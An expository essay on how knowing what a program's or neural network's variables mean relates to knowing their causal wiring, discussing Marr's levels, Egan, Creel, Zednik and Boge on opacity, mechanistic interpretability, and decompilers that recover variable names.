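# What a program's variables mean and how they are wired: explanation in opaque computing systems

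## The meaning of a variable and its wiring: the background

In a computer program, a line such as y = x + 5 sets y to five more than whatever number x holds. A reader who knows this may still not know what the line is for. The same line could add a five-pound delivery fee to the price of an order or work out how old someone will be in five years. Philosophers of computing and of mind, and lately researchers who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, argue over how knowledge of the way a system's internal quantities affect one another relates to knowledge of what those quantities stand for.

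The line comes from Chris Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which compares trained neural networks with compiled programs. Olah calls the line "meaningless" to anyone who does not know what x and y are. In the next sentence, he adds that x and y ultimately get their meaning from how operations elsewhere in the program use them. The two remarks are in slight tension. If meaning comes from use, a reader who can see enough of the program should be able to work out what x and y mean, so it is not obvious that meaning is a separate thing to know.

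The state of a system is its whole condition at a moment. For a computer, that is everything its memory and processor hold. A variable is a part or aspect of the state that can take different values and that an explanation treats as one unit. Wiring means causal structure, i.e. which variables change which others, and by what rule. It includes more than physical wires. For example, the line of code y = x + 5 is wiring, because raising x by one before the line runs makes y one higher, while changing y afterwards does not change x.

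The content of a variable's value is what the value stands for, such as a price or an age. The function computed is the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. On this line, the shop's program and the age program both compute the function "add five". The function is distinct from the line's purpose, which is to charge for delivery in the shop's program but not in the age program. An explanation is an answer to a question about why or how a system behaves as it does, and questions about a single line can need very different answers. For example, y is 25 because x was 20 and the line adds five. But the shop's line adds five rather than six because the courier charges five pounds, which nobody could learn from the line itself.

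### Vehicle and content

Philosophers call the internal state that carries a content its vehicle. On a paper map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, a forum essay on AI interpretability, extends this illustration to programs that classify images, where the contents might be dog heads or fur and the vehicles are aspects of the program's internal activity.

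The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defines a representation's vehicle (the wiring) and its content (the meaning). A vehicle is a physically realized state or structure, and a representation has all its effects through its vehicle. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and it is accurate only if they are that way. A state with content can therefore be wrong, while a voltage described only as a voltage cannot. If the variable x represents the cost of an order and holds 20 when the order costs 22, x is wrong, even though every part of the machine may be working as its designers intended.

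Egan's example is an adding machine. Two physical states, $p_1$ and $p_2$, cause the machine to go into a third, $p_3$. One mapping, the realization function, connects these physical states with numerals $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$; it might, for instance, count every voltage within a certain range as the same digit. A further mapping, the interpretation function $f_I$, connects the numerals with numbers. The machine adds if its causal transitions respect the sums, that is, if

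$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2)$$

so that the states standing for 2 and 3 lead to the state standing for 5. The numerals are the vehicles here and the numbers are their content.

Egan separates mathematical content, the numbers a mechanism computes over, from what she calls cognitive content, which is specific to a task. In a theory of vision, the cognitive content of an internal state might be a change in depth or in the slant of a surface. In the shop's program and the age program, x has the same mathematical content, but its numbers represent different things. So a person can fail to know what a variable means in two ways. They may not know that a pattern of voltages stands for 20, or they may know that but not know that 20 is a price.

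### Marr's cash register

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) sets out the best-known scheme for sorting explanations of information-processing systems. Marr held that fully understanding such a system requires understanding it at three levels, and he illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

At the level of computational theory, one asks what the register does and why. What it does is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers that takes (3, 4) to 7 in whatever notation anyone writes them. The "why" asks for a reason to add the prices and not, say, multiply them. Marr finds the reason in four rules that shoppers would accept as fair:

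1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In mathematical terms, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Read that way, they do not quite define addition, although Marr says it is a theorem that they do. A shop that combined two prices a and b by charging the cube root of a³ + b³ would obey all four rules, but it would charge about £1.26 for two £1 loaves. The rule about piles does exclude this shop if it is read in the everyday way, because a customer who paid for the loaves separately would pay £2. But that reading already assumes that separate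 payments add up, which is a fact about money. Marr's larger point still holds, and is perhaps clearer, that addition is the right operation because of how people buy things and how money works, which no inspection of the register would reveal.

The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register adds. A designer has to choose a notation and a procedure. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The procedure also depends on the notation, since carrying when a sum exceeds 9 makes sense only in base ten.

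The hardware level consists of the gears or transistors that carry out the procedure. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the cash register. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term "multiple realizability" to mean that many algorithms can compute one function and many kinds of hardware can run one algorithm.

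Marr thought researchers of his time neglected the computational theory. He wrote that studying the wiring and interactions of cells in the visual system can explain how the cells behave as they do, but not why their receptive fields (the patches of the visual scene to which they respond) have circular symmetry and a characteristic arrangement of excitation and inhibition. He argued that explaining this requires some mathematics of filtering, just as understanding how birds fly requires aerodynamics as well as the study of feathers.

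### How the levels cut across meaning and wiring

Marr's distinction between the computational theory and the two lower levels does not match the distinction between meaning and wiring. The computational theory includes both a mapping and a reason for it. The mapping concerns only numbers, so a machine that adds ages could share it, while the reason concerns groceries. The middle level is also mixed, since it includes both representations and steps. The steps by which some numerals replace others are wiring. The numerals are vehicles, but calling them representations of numbers already gives them content. Only the hardware level is fairly purely a matter of wiring, and it describes the wiring in finer detail than the algorithm does.

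Ron McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that moving down from one of Marr's levels to the next changes the description in two ways at once. It divides the system into smaller parts, and it drops the context in which the parts work. These changes can also occur separately. McClamrock's example is a processor instruction that stores the contents of register A at the memory address held in register X (registers are the processor's own small stores). At one place in a program, this action may amount to setting the carry digit from the last addition, and at another, to adding a new letter to a line of text. The part is the same size in both descriptions and does the same thing physically, and only the context differs.

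The same holds for y = x + 5. Going from "adds five" to "adds the delivery fee" takes in more of the surroundings without moving to a larger component. McClamrock finds the same conflation in Zenon Pylyshyn's rival scheme, which has a semantic, a symbolic and a physical level. He thinks the number of levels of organisation in a system must be determined empirically, case by case. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels rather than three, with a separate level at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms before hardware realises them.

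### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by connected units, each of which holds a number called its activation. The units are usually arranged in layers. Input units take their activations from outside (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, for example), output units hold the result, and hidden units lie between them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. To find a unit's activation, the computer multiplies each sending unit's activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns any value below a threshold into zero. If the sending units hold 0.6 and 0.4 and the weights are 2 and −0.5, the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The weights are found by training. In the most widely used supervised method, according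 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, they start at random values, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, each time adjusting all the weights slightly to bring the two closer. This typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, produced random noise at first, then a sort of babble, and finally fairly good pronunciation.

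A model's weights are numbers in a file. Anyone with the file can read them, trace any activation back to the activations that produced it, and in principle redo the whole calculation by hand. But the file contains no program in the ordinary sense, with named variables and a programmer's comments, because nobody wrote one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of billions of weights that no human can easily decipher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise describes the company's own models as inscrutable to their developers. Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity. Part of the difficulty, and the starting point of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is that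 single units often respond in patterns that match no human concept. Someone reading the weights therefore does not know which variables to ask about, whereas someone reading y = x + 5 can at least ask about x and y.

Marr's scheme gives limited help here. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that when researchers apply it to machine learning, they put the training objective at the computational level, the network's architecture and learning procedure at the algorithmic level, and the software and chips at the implementation level. This list has no obvious place for the procedure that the trained network follows when it runs, which is different from the learning procedure that produced it.

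The field's vocabulary also blurs vehicle and content. Researchers who study a network's internal mechanisms often explain it in terms of "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a unit or a combination of activations, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Distinguishing these senses helps separate two lines of research. One asks what a language model represents, for instance whether it represents causes in the world or only patterns among words. The other asks which internal states do the representing. Researchers can make progress on either question while stuck on the other.

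### Two questions

The wiring in the single line does not settle what its variables mean, since the line could be about fees or ages. More of the wiring would help distinguish the two programs. In the shop's program, x gets its value from a list of prices and y ends up as a charge on a customer's card, while in the other program x comes from a date of birth. Anyone who knew all the causal connections, including those outside the computer, could say which program was which. It remains open whether those connections make x a price or are only good evidence that it is one. Williams and colleagues raise the problem for networks by asking what makes an internal state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. In Egan's view, the causal facts constrain the answer without fully determining it, and the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation determine the rest. Her *Brains Blog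 precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan, 2026) adds that a state of the very same kind might have had a different content or none.

The other question is whether meaning explains anything that wiring does not. Williams and colleagues describe content as what makes sense of the cascade of causal interactions between vehicles. Egan disagrees, at least about cognitive content. She holds that a full computational theory explains an organism's success at a task without it, and that content is a gloss which helps people follow the theory and connect it with the ability it is meant to explain. Her full theory includes the mathematical function computed and the regular connections between internal states and the environment, so she does not claim that internal wiring is enough by itself, and Marr's remark about receptive fields does not refute her. She is a realist about vehicles and a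 pragmatist about content, a combination that may be unstable. Mace and Roskies call the two views "uneasy bedfellows" in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, a reply to her 2025 book.

Whether wiring settles meaning and whether explanation needs meaning are separate questions. Marr gives the example of a gas in a bottle. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle, although that description has to be consistent with a description of the particles. Meaning could relate to wiring in roughly the same way, so that wiring settles it but we still need it to explain what the system does. Egan holds nearly the reverse, that the causal facts leave cognitive content partly open and the explanation can do without it.

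## What can be unknown about an opaque system

People can read all of a network's weights and still not know how it works, so a system can be opaque even when no part of it is hidden. The usual starting point for defining opacity is *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote with scientific simulations in mind. By his definition, a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements".

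Under this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. A payroll program can be opaque to the staff it pays but not to the programmer who wrote it, and ten years later it may be opaque to her too, because she has forgotten how it works. Only ignorance of relevant elements counts, and relevance varies between people. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a particular step to see that the theorem holds, while another finds the step too trivial to matter. He says that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process, but he gives no general criterion. His definition also treats someone who doesn't know one relevant element the same as someone who knows none of them, though he remarks that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves.

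Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning and describes the elements in more detail. An element might be a step in the processing or a momentary change of state, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. (Zednik writes that the agent must also know the element, but then nobody could be ignorant of a relevant element and no system would be opaque. He presumably means that the agent could cite it if she knew it.) The elements can be physical, like the magnetisation of a register, or mathematical, like a string of binary digits. They can also be reasons, such as the fact that the string represents a goal. He considers all of these equally real and thinks the right ones to look for depend on who is asking. A network's developers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though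 they usually have all its weights.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about simulations. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. Someone who wants to know about turbulence could have the whole tape and still lack the relevant elements.

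Humphreys also defines a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Zednik takes "impossible" to depend on an agent's limited time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysing a system could stop it from being essentially opaque. This reading fits badly with the phrase about the agent's nature, which better tools would not change. It fits better with Humphreys's insistence, in the same paper, that philosophers of computational science should attend to what is possible in practice.

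### Algorithm, code and run

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that can be missing when a system is opaque. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with specific hardware and data. Creel considers only opacity that affects skilled users and sets aside trade secrets and lack of training, although both make a system opaque by Humphreys's definition.

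She argues that a person can have any one of the three without the others. For example, someone has only functional transparency if they know that a program sorts names by repeatedly going through a list and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, but have not read the code or seen the list it sorted this morning. They can still work out what the program will do with any list.

Creel's example is LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME takes one decision by a trained classifier, tests how the classifier treats similar cases, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If a medical system has diagnosed flu, LIME might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. The medical system itself weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never produces such a list. Creel counts the list as functional transparency because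 it is accurate for that decision. This seems generous, because a doctor who reads the list learns roughly how the output depends on a few symptoms for patients like this one, and so learns something about the function computed but not about the algorithm.

A small neural network can have structural transparency without functional transparency. Anyone with the weights can follow its calculation from input to classification. Creel says that in this sense we can know how the code realises the algorithm, yet we may not know why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributes. It is hard to see how someone could know how an algorithm is realised without knowing which algorithm it is. The answer may lie in a footnote where Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the decision procedure that results.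 The network also runs by a routine of multiplying, adding and thresholding. A programmer can know exactly how the code carries out that routine without knowing what procedure the trained weights amount to.

Run transparency can also occur alone. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and circuits can detect the flips. An engineer who sees the record of a flip knows why that run produced a bad number, even if she knows neither the algorithm nor the code.

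Creel's other example of run transparency is less clear. Google researchers took a network that could recognise dumbbells, started with an image of random noise, and repeatedly used the network to choose whichever of two random changes brought the image closer to "dumbbell". The final pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. Creel classifies this as run transparency because it revealed something about the training data, which presumably had few dumbbells without someone holding them. But the pictures also show which features push the network towards the label, which seems to be knowledge of its decision procedure. In a trained system, the data from one run (the training) shape the algorithm in all later runs, so it isn't surprising that the categories overlap.

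### Patched climate models

A program can be functionally opaque even if people wrote every line of it. Creel takes her example from Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who wrote about climate models in 2010. A climate model combines many smaller models, such as those of ocean circulation, sea ice and the reflectivity of clouds. When scientists add another, the whole model often stops working properly, and somebody fixes it with a kludge, a local patch that has no theoretical motivation and doesn't represent anything about clouds or ice.

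In Creel's terms, kludges make a model functionally opaque because they can change its algorithm so that it differs from the one in the documentation. Lenhard and Winsberg held that scientists understand such a model when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. They thought no method would ever achieve this for some complex climate models, and concluded that scientists should stop trying.

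Creel disagrees, partly because she thinks they ask for the wrong thing. She draws a comparison with Ray Fair's 1978 election model, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors enough to re-elect the party in power. A political scientist can trace the model's success to that one component and still not know why the economy affects how people vote.

She makes a related objection to Humphreys, who had suggested in an earlier book that slowing a process down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. She replies that speed can't be the problem, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who had checked every step might not see how the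 steps work together to produce the result.

Some of the knowledge that Creel places under run transparency is about how the input data were produced rather than about the machine. Courts in the United States have used programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and these often take the number of previous arrests as an input. If the police arrest people of one race more often than others for the same crimes, the scores inherit the bias. To detect this, one has to know how the arrest records came about, because neither the algorithm nor the code would show it.

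### Four questions about a loan assessor

Zednik has a separate question for facts of this sort, which concern the world outside the machine. He adapts Marr's levels into four questions about an opaque system: what it does, why it does it, how it does it, and where. His main example, taken from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), is a program that assesses loan applications for a bank. Its developers trained it on earlier applicants' records. It takes a new applicant's details in variables such as INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS and produces a number in the variable RISK.

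The answer to the what-question is a transition function f, which maps each input state $s_{in}$ to an output state $s_{out}$. For the loan assessor, f gives the value of RISK for every combination of input values. A bank teller needs to know a little of this, for instance that the program expects a date of birth as YYYYMMDD, not DDMMYYYY, and that RISK is the number to pass to the back office. The teller does not need to know whether a RISK of 0.794 is high.

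The why-question concerns people and money. Applicants really do have incomes and addresses, and some really do fail to repay. Zednik writes f′ for the regularity that connects these things in the world. To answer the why-question is to show that f tracks f′. He presents this as a diagram, but the requirement can also be written as a formula. If r(s) is whatever a state s represents, then f tracks f′ when

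$$r(f(s_{in})) \approx f'(r(s_{in}))$$

The left side of the formula is what the machine's output stands for after it runs. The right side is how risky it is to lend to people like the real applicant whom the input describes. Suppose 80 out of 100 past applicants with a certain profile failed to repay. If the program gives that profile a RISK of 0.8, and 0.8 stands for an 80% chance of default, the two sides agree. The formula has the same form as Egan's condition for an adding machine, with the risk of lending in place of addition. The match is only approximate because f′ is a correlation, and two people with the same income, age and address may behave differently.

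Zednik says that answering a why-question means "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned or now operates. How- and where-questions require looking inside the system. A how-question asks which mediating states $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$, and which transitions between them, lead from input to output. These states and transitions make up the program that the trained system runs, not the learning algorithm. A where-question asks which physical parts $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_m$ realise those states and transitions.

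| Question | What answers it | Who mostly needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The transition function f | Operators, such as the teller who enters an applicant's details |
| Why? | The regularity f′ and its match with f | Bank staff who decide on loans; regulators; applicants; earlier applicants whose records the developers used |
| How? | The mediating states and transitions | Software engineers who repair or improve the program |
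| Where? | The physical parts | Hardware engineers; sometimes regulators and applicants |

Zednik gives cases where the bottom row matters even for software that runs on ordinary chips. After a fatal crash, investigators may have to recover data from a self-driving car that no longer works, and need to know which component held it. An applicant may want to know which country a bank's computers store her records in, because the law differs between countries.

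Zednik also uses the scheme to interpret the European Union's data protection law. On his reading, the law may entitle a refused applicant to know that a low income counted against her, but not how the program represents incomes or calculates with them. He thinks this limit is reasonable because she owns her personal data and the company owns the program. He acknowledges that legal scholars dispute whether the law creates a right to explanation at all.

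The division of labour is less neat than it looks in the table. Zednik's regulator wants to know whether the program associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. Birthplace is not among the variables he names, but HOME_ADDRESS could stand in for it if many immigrants live in certain districts. The regulator therefore has to learn whether RISK rises for those addresses, which is a fact about f, and who lives there, which is a fact about the town. She can learn the first by changing the address on a test application and seeing what happens to RISK, so Zednik is right that she need not look inside the program. But studying the town alone is not enough, since a census would show her who lives at those addresses but not how the addresses affect RISK.

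### The tank classifier

A system can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Zednik illustrates this with a story about a neural network that learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story works as an illustration even if it is false. Zednik calls it "probably apocryphal" and cites research by Gwern Branwen, whose page *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened. In that page's version, the photographs showed either tanks or no tanks, and the network detected the time of day.

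In the story, the network labels every photograph in the collection correctly. Two regularities in the world fit this equally well, one between pictures and the allegiance of tanks and one between pictures and the weather. More checking against the same collection would not reveal which one the network tracks, but a photograph of a friendly tank on a cloudy day would. So the "what" was correct only for the photographs people had tried. A complete description of f would reveal the mistake because it would include the network's output for friendly tanks under cloud. Even then, f would relate patterns of pixels to labels, and a person would still have to recognize those patterns as bad weather.

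Zednik suggests that heatmaps could reveal the error. One technique for making them, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backward from the network's output. It uses the activations and weights to assign each unit in each layer a share of the responsibility for that output, ending with the input pixels. The heatmap highlights the pixels with the largest shares. In a network that reads handwritten digits, these pixels might form the shape of a 2, and Zednik takes this to show that the output is "2" because the picture shows a 2. For the tank classifier, the highlighted pixels would probably look like clouds.

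Investigators using the technique answer a why-question by examining the network's internal activations and weights. "Looking out" therefore better describes what the answer is about than how an investigator has to find it. A heatmap gives an answer only if a person recognises something in it, and Zednik admits that a system may track features that no human can easily recognise or name.

### Meaning inside the how-answer

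The same difficulty affects how-questions, although Zednik's definition of them mentions only states and transitions. He expects that the loan-assessment program would probably combine inputs such as age and income in complicated ways into categories of its own, rather than simply add up their weighted values. He imagines that these categories would roughly correspond to character traits such as honest, persevering or foolhardy. A man who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money) might seem unremarkable to a bank employee, while the program classifies him as foolhardy and therefore risky. Zednik says engineers who want to understand how the program works would benefit from identifying these categories and how they contribute to the output.

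But "foolhardy" describes the applicant. A description of the wiring alone would mention only a mediating state, say $s_3$, which takes a high value for some combinations of inputs and raises RISK when it does. An engineer who calls this state foolhardiness is claiming that $s_3$ tracks a trait that some people have, and would have to check this by looking at people. In effect, the what-question and the why-question come up again for $s_3$, because it has its own transition function from the inputs, and that function may or may not track a regularity in the world.

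The engineer can do some things without a name for $s_3$, such as halving its effect on RISK to see whether the program's predictions improve. She needs the name more when judging whether the bank should use $s_3$ at all, because a bank might defend rejecting people for recklessness but could not defend rejecting them for a trait that only looks like recklessness in the records, such as having been poor. The name also helps her guess what the program will do with applicants unlike any it has processed.

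The techniques that Zednik recommends for how-questions rely on content in this way. Bau and colleagues (2018) studied networks that generate photorealistic pictures, including pictures of churches, and found groups of units associated with trees. When they switched those units off, trees disappeared from the pictures. Zednik calls a variable a feature-detector if it responds reliably to a feature, if other variables do not respond to it similarly, and if it has a significant effect on the output. The effect on the output is a matter of wiring, but one cannot even state the other conditions without mentioning the feature. (Since these networks make pictures, he notes, "feature-generator" would be more accurate.)

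Hupkes and colleagues (2018) asked how networks evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket as it closes, or it could keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs where necessary. After reading the 3, a network using the bracket method should represent −1, the value of 2 − 3, while one keeping a running total should represent 6, the value of 5 − 2 + 3. The researchers trained other networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to read these numbers from the first networks' activations, and the results fitted the running total better. Their answer to the how-question is the sequence of numbers that the internal states represent. Reaching it required someone to think of the two methods beforehand, and Zednik points out that it offers no obvious way to intervene on the network.

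Zednik is aware of the problem and ends by asking whether researchers could do without semantic interpretation and instead describe systems mathematically, using approximations and fewer dimensions, as some cognitive scientists now do with the brain. That might satisfy an engineer, but he concedes that it matters that ordinary people know why a bank has turned them down. He suggests that they might have to rely on expert witnesses, much as they already rely on scientists.

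### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge divides opacity in deep neural networks differently, into two dimensions. The first concerns how a network works, in particular how training on data changes the function it computes. The second concerns what the network has learned, that is, which features of the data its success depends on. Boge argues that these are independent because researchers can investigate each while ignoring the other. In 2017, for example, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information a network's hidden layers carried about its inputs and about the desired outputs at successive stages of training. Their method did not depend on what the data represented.

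Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) did nearly the opposite. Their network picked out signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data, and they removed all information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. In one version of the task, the network still partly succeeded without information about mass. When they also removed information about the rapidity difference, a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, the network could only guess. They learned what the network's success depended on without following how it had trained.

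Boge and Zednik use the same words for different things. The learning algorithm is central to Boge's "how", but Zednik's how-question leaves it out, and Boge's "what" has little to do with Zednik's. Discovering that the tank classifier relies on clouds, or that a mediating state tracks foolhardiness, would tell us what a network has learned in Boge's sense. Zednik would put the first discovery under "why" and the second under "how". Boge's division is in this respect closer to the distinction between content and wiring, since it groups together everything about what the network has picked up from the world, wherever in the network it is.

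Boge claims that ignorance of what a system has learned is unique to deep learning and does not arise for simulations, because a simulation's builders start from a conception of what they want to simulate. The contrast with simulations is plausible, but the restriction to deep learning seems too strong, since any method that fits a great many parameters to data might pick up something nobody has thought of.

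The tank classifier would have been an example of the Clever Hans problem, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching it. In a later paper, Boge describes an "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a gap between a network's scientific success and human understanding. He opens with a January 2020 comment by a staff member of Foldit, an online game about protein folding. The staff member pointed out that AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, had improved such predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

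Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek could find out what their network relied on because physicists already had the concepts of mass and rapidity. If the network had relied on a quantity no physicist had thought of, removing the known ones might at most have shown that they did not explain its success.

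## Dividing a system's state into variables

To find out what their network relied on, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek needed a list of physical quantities they could remove from the data. Describing a system's wiring likewise requires a list of the variables that affect one another, and explaining content requires a list of the states that have it. So someone has to decide which parts of a system's state to treat as variables. In y = x + 5, the programmer has already decided. But a computer's memory is only a long row of bits, and a network's activations a long row of numbers, and people could divide either in many ways.

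### Olah's comparison

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedures trained networks follow. Olah compares their job with reverse engineering, in which someone studies a program without its source code (the text that the programmer wrote). They usually have only the binary, i.e. the machine instructions that a compiler produced from that text. He pairs the elements of the two jobs roughly as follows:

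| Ordinary program | Neural network | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters, mainly the weights | A complete description of what the system does, in a form that people can't easily read |
| Processor | Architecture | The fixed machinery that carries out the description |
| Memory | Activations | The state, which changes from one input to the next |
| Variable, or location in memory | Unit, or direction in the space of activations | A piece of the state that a person can understand separately |

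A direction here is a fixed combination of units, such as two parts of one unit to one part of another.

Olah uses the comparison to explain how people could understand a program that has too many possible inputs to check. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white pictures of ten pixels by ten, so nobody could go through them all to understand a program that classifies them. Yet programmers understand programs with far larger inputs, because code describes what happens to every input without listing the inputs. The line y = x + 5 covers every value of x. A network's weights are also a finite description, although the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible images, and Olah was once quite invested in understanding only what a network does with those. He now thinks that they still vary too much, since any object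 could enter a photograph from any side.

A finite description helps only people who can understand it, and Olah thinks they need variables to do so. Many researchers put more emphasis on modularity, the division of a system into fairly self-contained parts. Olah replies that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory had no division into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". In his view, meaningful variables make understanding possible and modularity makes it easier. He bases this argument on programmers' experience, not experiments. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Olah describes meaningful variables as the ultimate kind of modularity. If every activation had a clear meaning, a person could understand each weight on its own, as a connection between two meaningful activations.

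The tension between his two remarks about y = x + 5 appears here as a circular dependency. We understand a weight only if we understand the two activations it connects, but those activations get their meaning from operations that the weights determine. Reverse engineers get around this partly by starting with a program's inputs and outputs, since they generally know what those are. For some very simple networks, researchers can describe every operation mathematically in terms of inputs and outputs, with no variables in between. In other cases, they have to guess what a variable means, check whether the operations on it then make sense, and revise the guess if they don't.

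So the circularity affects the order of work, but it doesn't make understanding impossible. Someone can list the wiring between single bits or units without guessing what they mean, but grouping them into larger variables depends on such guesses.

### What a compiler discards

Ordinary software lets us test how far the wiring of variables can be separated from their meaning, because a compiler keeps a program's behaviour but discards its variable names, comments and programmer-defined types. (A type is a kind of data, such as a whole number or a point with two coordinates.) A decompiler tries to turn the compiled binary back into readable code. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two loops that add up the numbers from 0 to 9. They differ in form and variable names but compile to exactly the same instructions. A decompiler can recover a loop that adds up these numbers,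 but it gives the variables names like VAR1 and VAR2.

The decompiler also has to infer where one variable ends and the next begins. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that stores three characters followed by a four-byte number. The compiler inserts an unused byte after the characters to align the number. Nobody can tell from the binary whether the programmer declared three characters or declared four and never used the last, because both divisions predict the same behaviour.

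Decompilers sometimes invent variables too. For example, they commonly turn an instruction to return x + 5 into two steps, storing x + 5 in a new variable and then returning that variable. Cao and Leach (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery*, ran the decompiler Ghidra on a large collection of programs and could not match 62% of the variables it produced to any variable in the programmers' records. For another decompiler, Hex-Rays, the figure was 20% on a similar collection. Much of the difference may be because Ghidra handles those records badly. In one function, it listed the programmer's variable cpu_flags but put the value into a variable it had created.

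Lacomis and colleagues trained a neural network, DIRE, to predict the missing names. They collected 164,632 binaries of C programs from GitHub and decompiled each one twice, first with the programmer's names attached and then without. They matched the variables in the two versions by the set of instructions that access each variable, which almost always identifies it. On programs kept out of training, DIRE produced exactly the original name 74.3% of the time. Many of these programs contained library functions that were also in the training data, and DIRE's accuracy was 85.5% for functions in the training data and 35.3% for the rest.

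Chen and colleagues trained a later model, DIRTY, to predict both names and types, with 48,888 types to choose from. On their own collection of 75,656 binaries, it recovered 66.4% of names overall and 36.9% in functions absent from its training data. It recovered 75.8% of types overall and 56.4% in the unseen functions. Types should be easier to predict because a variable's size in memory rules many of them out, but always guessing the most common type of the right size was correct only 23.6% of the time. These models date from 2019 and 2021, so the percentages don't show what current models could do.

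Chen and colleagues call names and custom types "technically impossible to recover", yet they recover most of them by combining the binary with training data. The binary shows how the program uses a variable, and the training data show what programmers usually call variables used that way. Wiring is therefore good evidence about meaning for someone who also knows programmers' habits.

A person might also need to know about the operating system, as one of DIRE's mistakes shows. A function for opening files takes three inputs, and DIRE correctly named the first two filename and mode. It called the third create, whereas the programmer had called it is_private. If the third input is zero, the function opens the file in the normal way. Otherwise, it opens the file for writing with the number 384, which on Unix-like systems is a code that lets only the file's owner read or write it. "Create" is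 a poor name because opening a file for writing in the normal way would create it too. The evidence for "private" is in the binary, but only a reader who knows what 384 means can use it.

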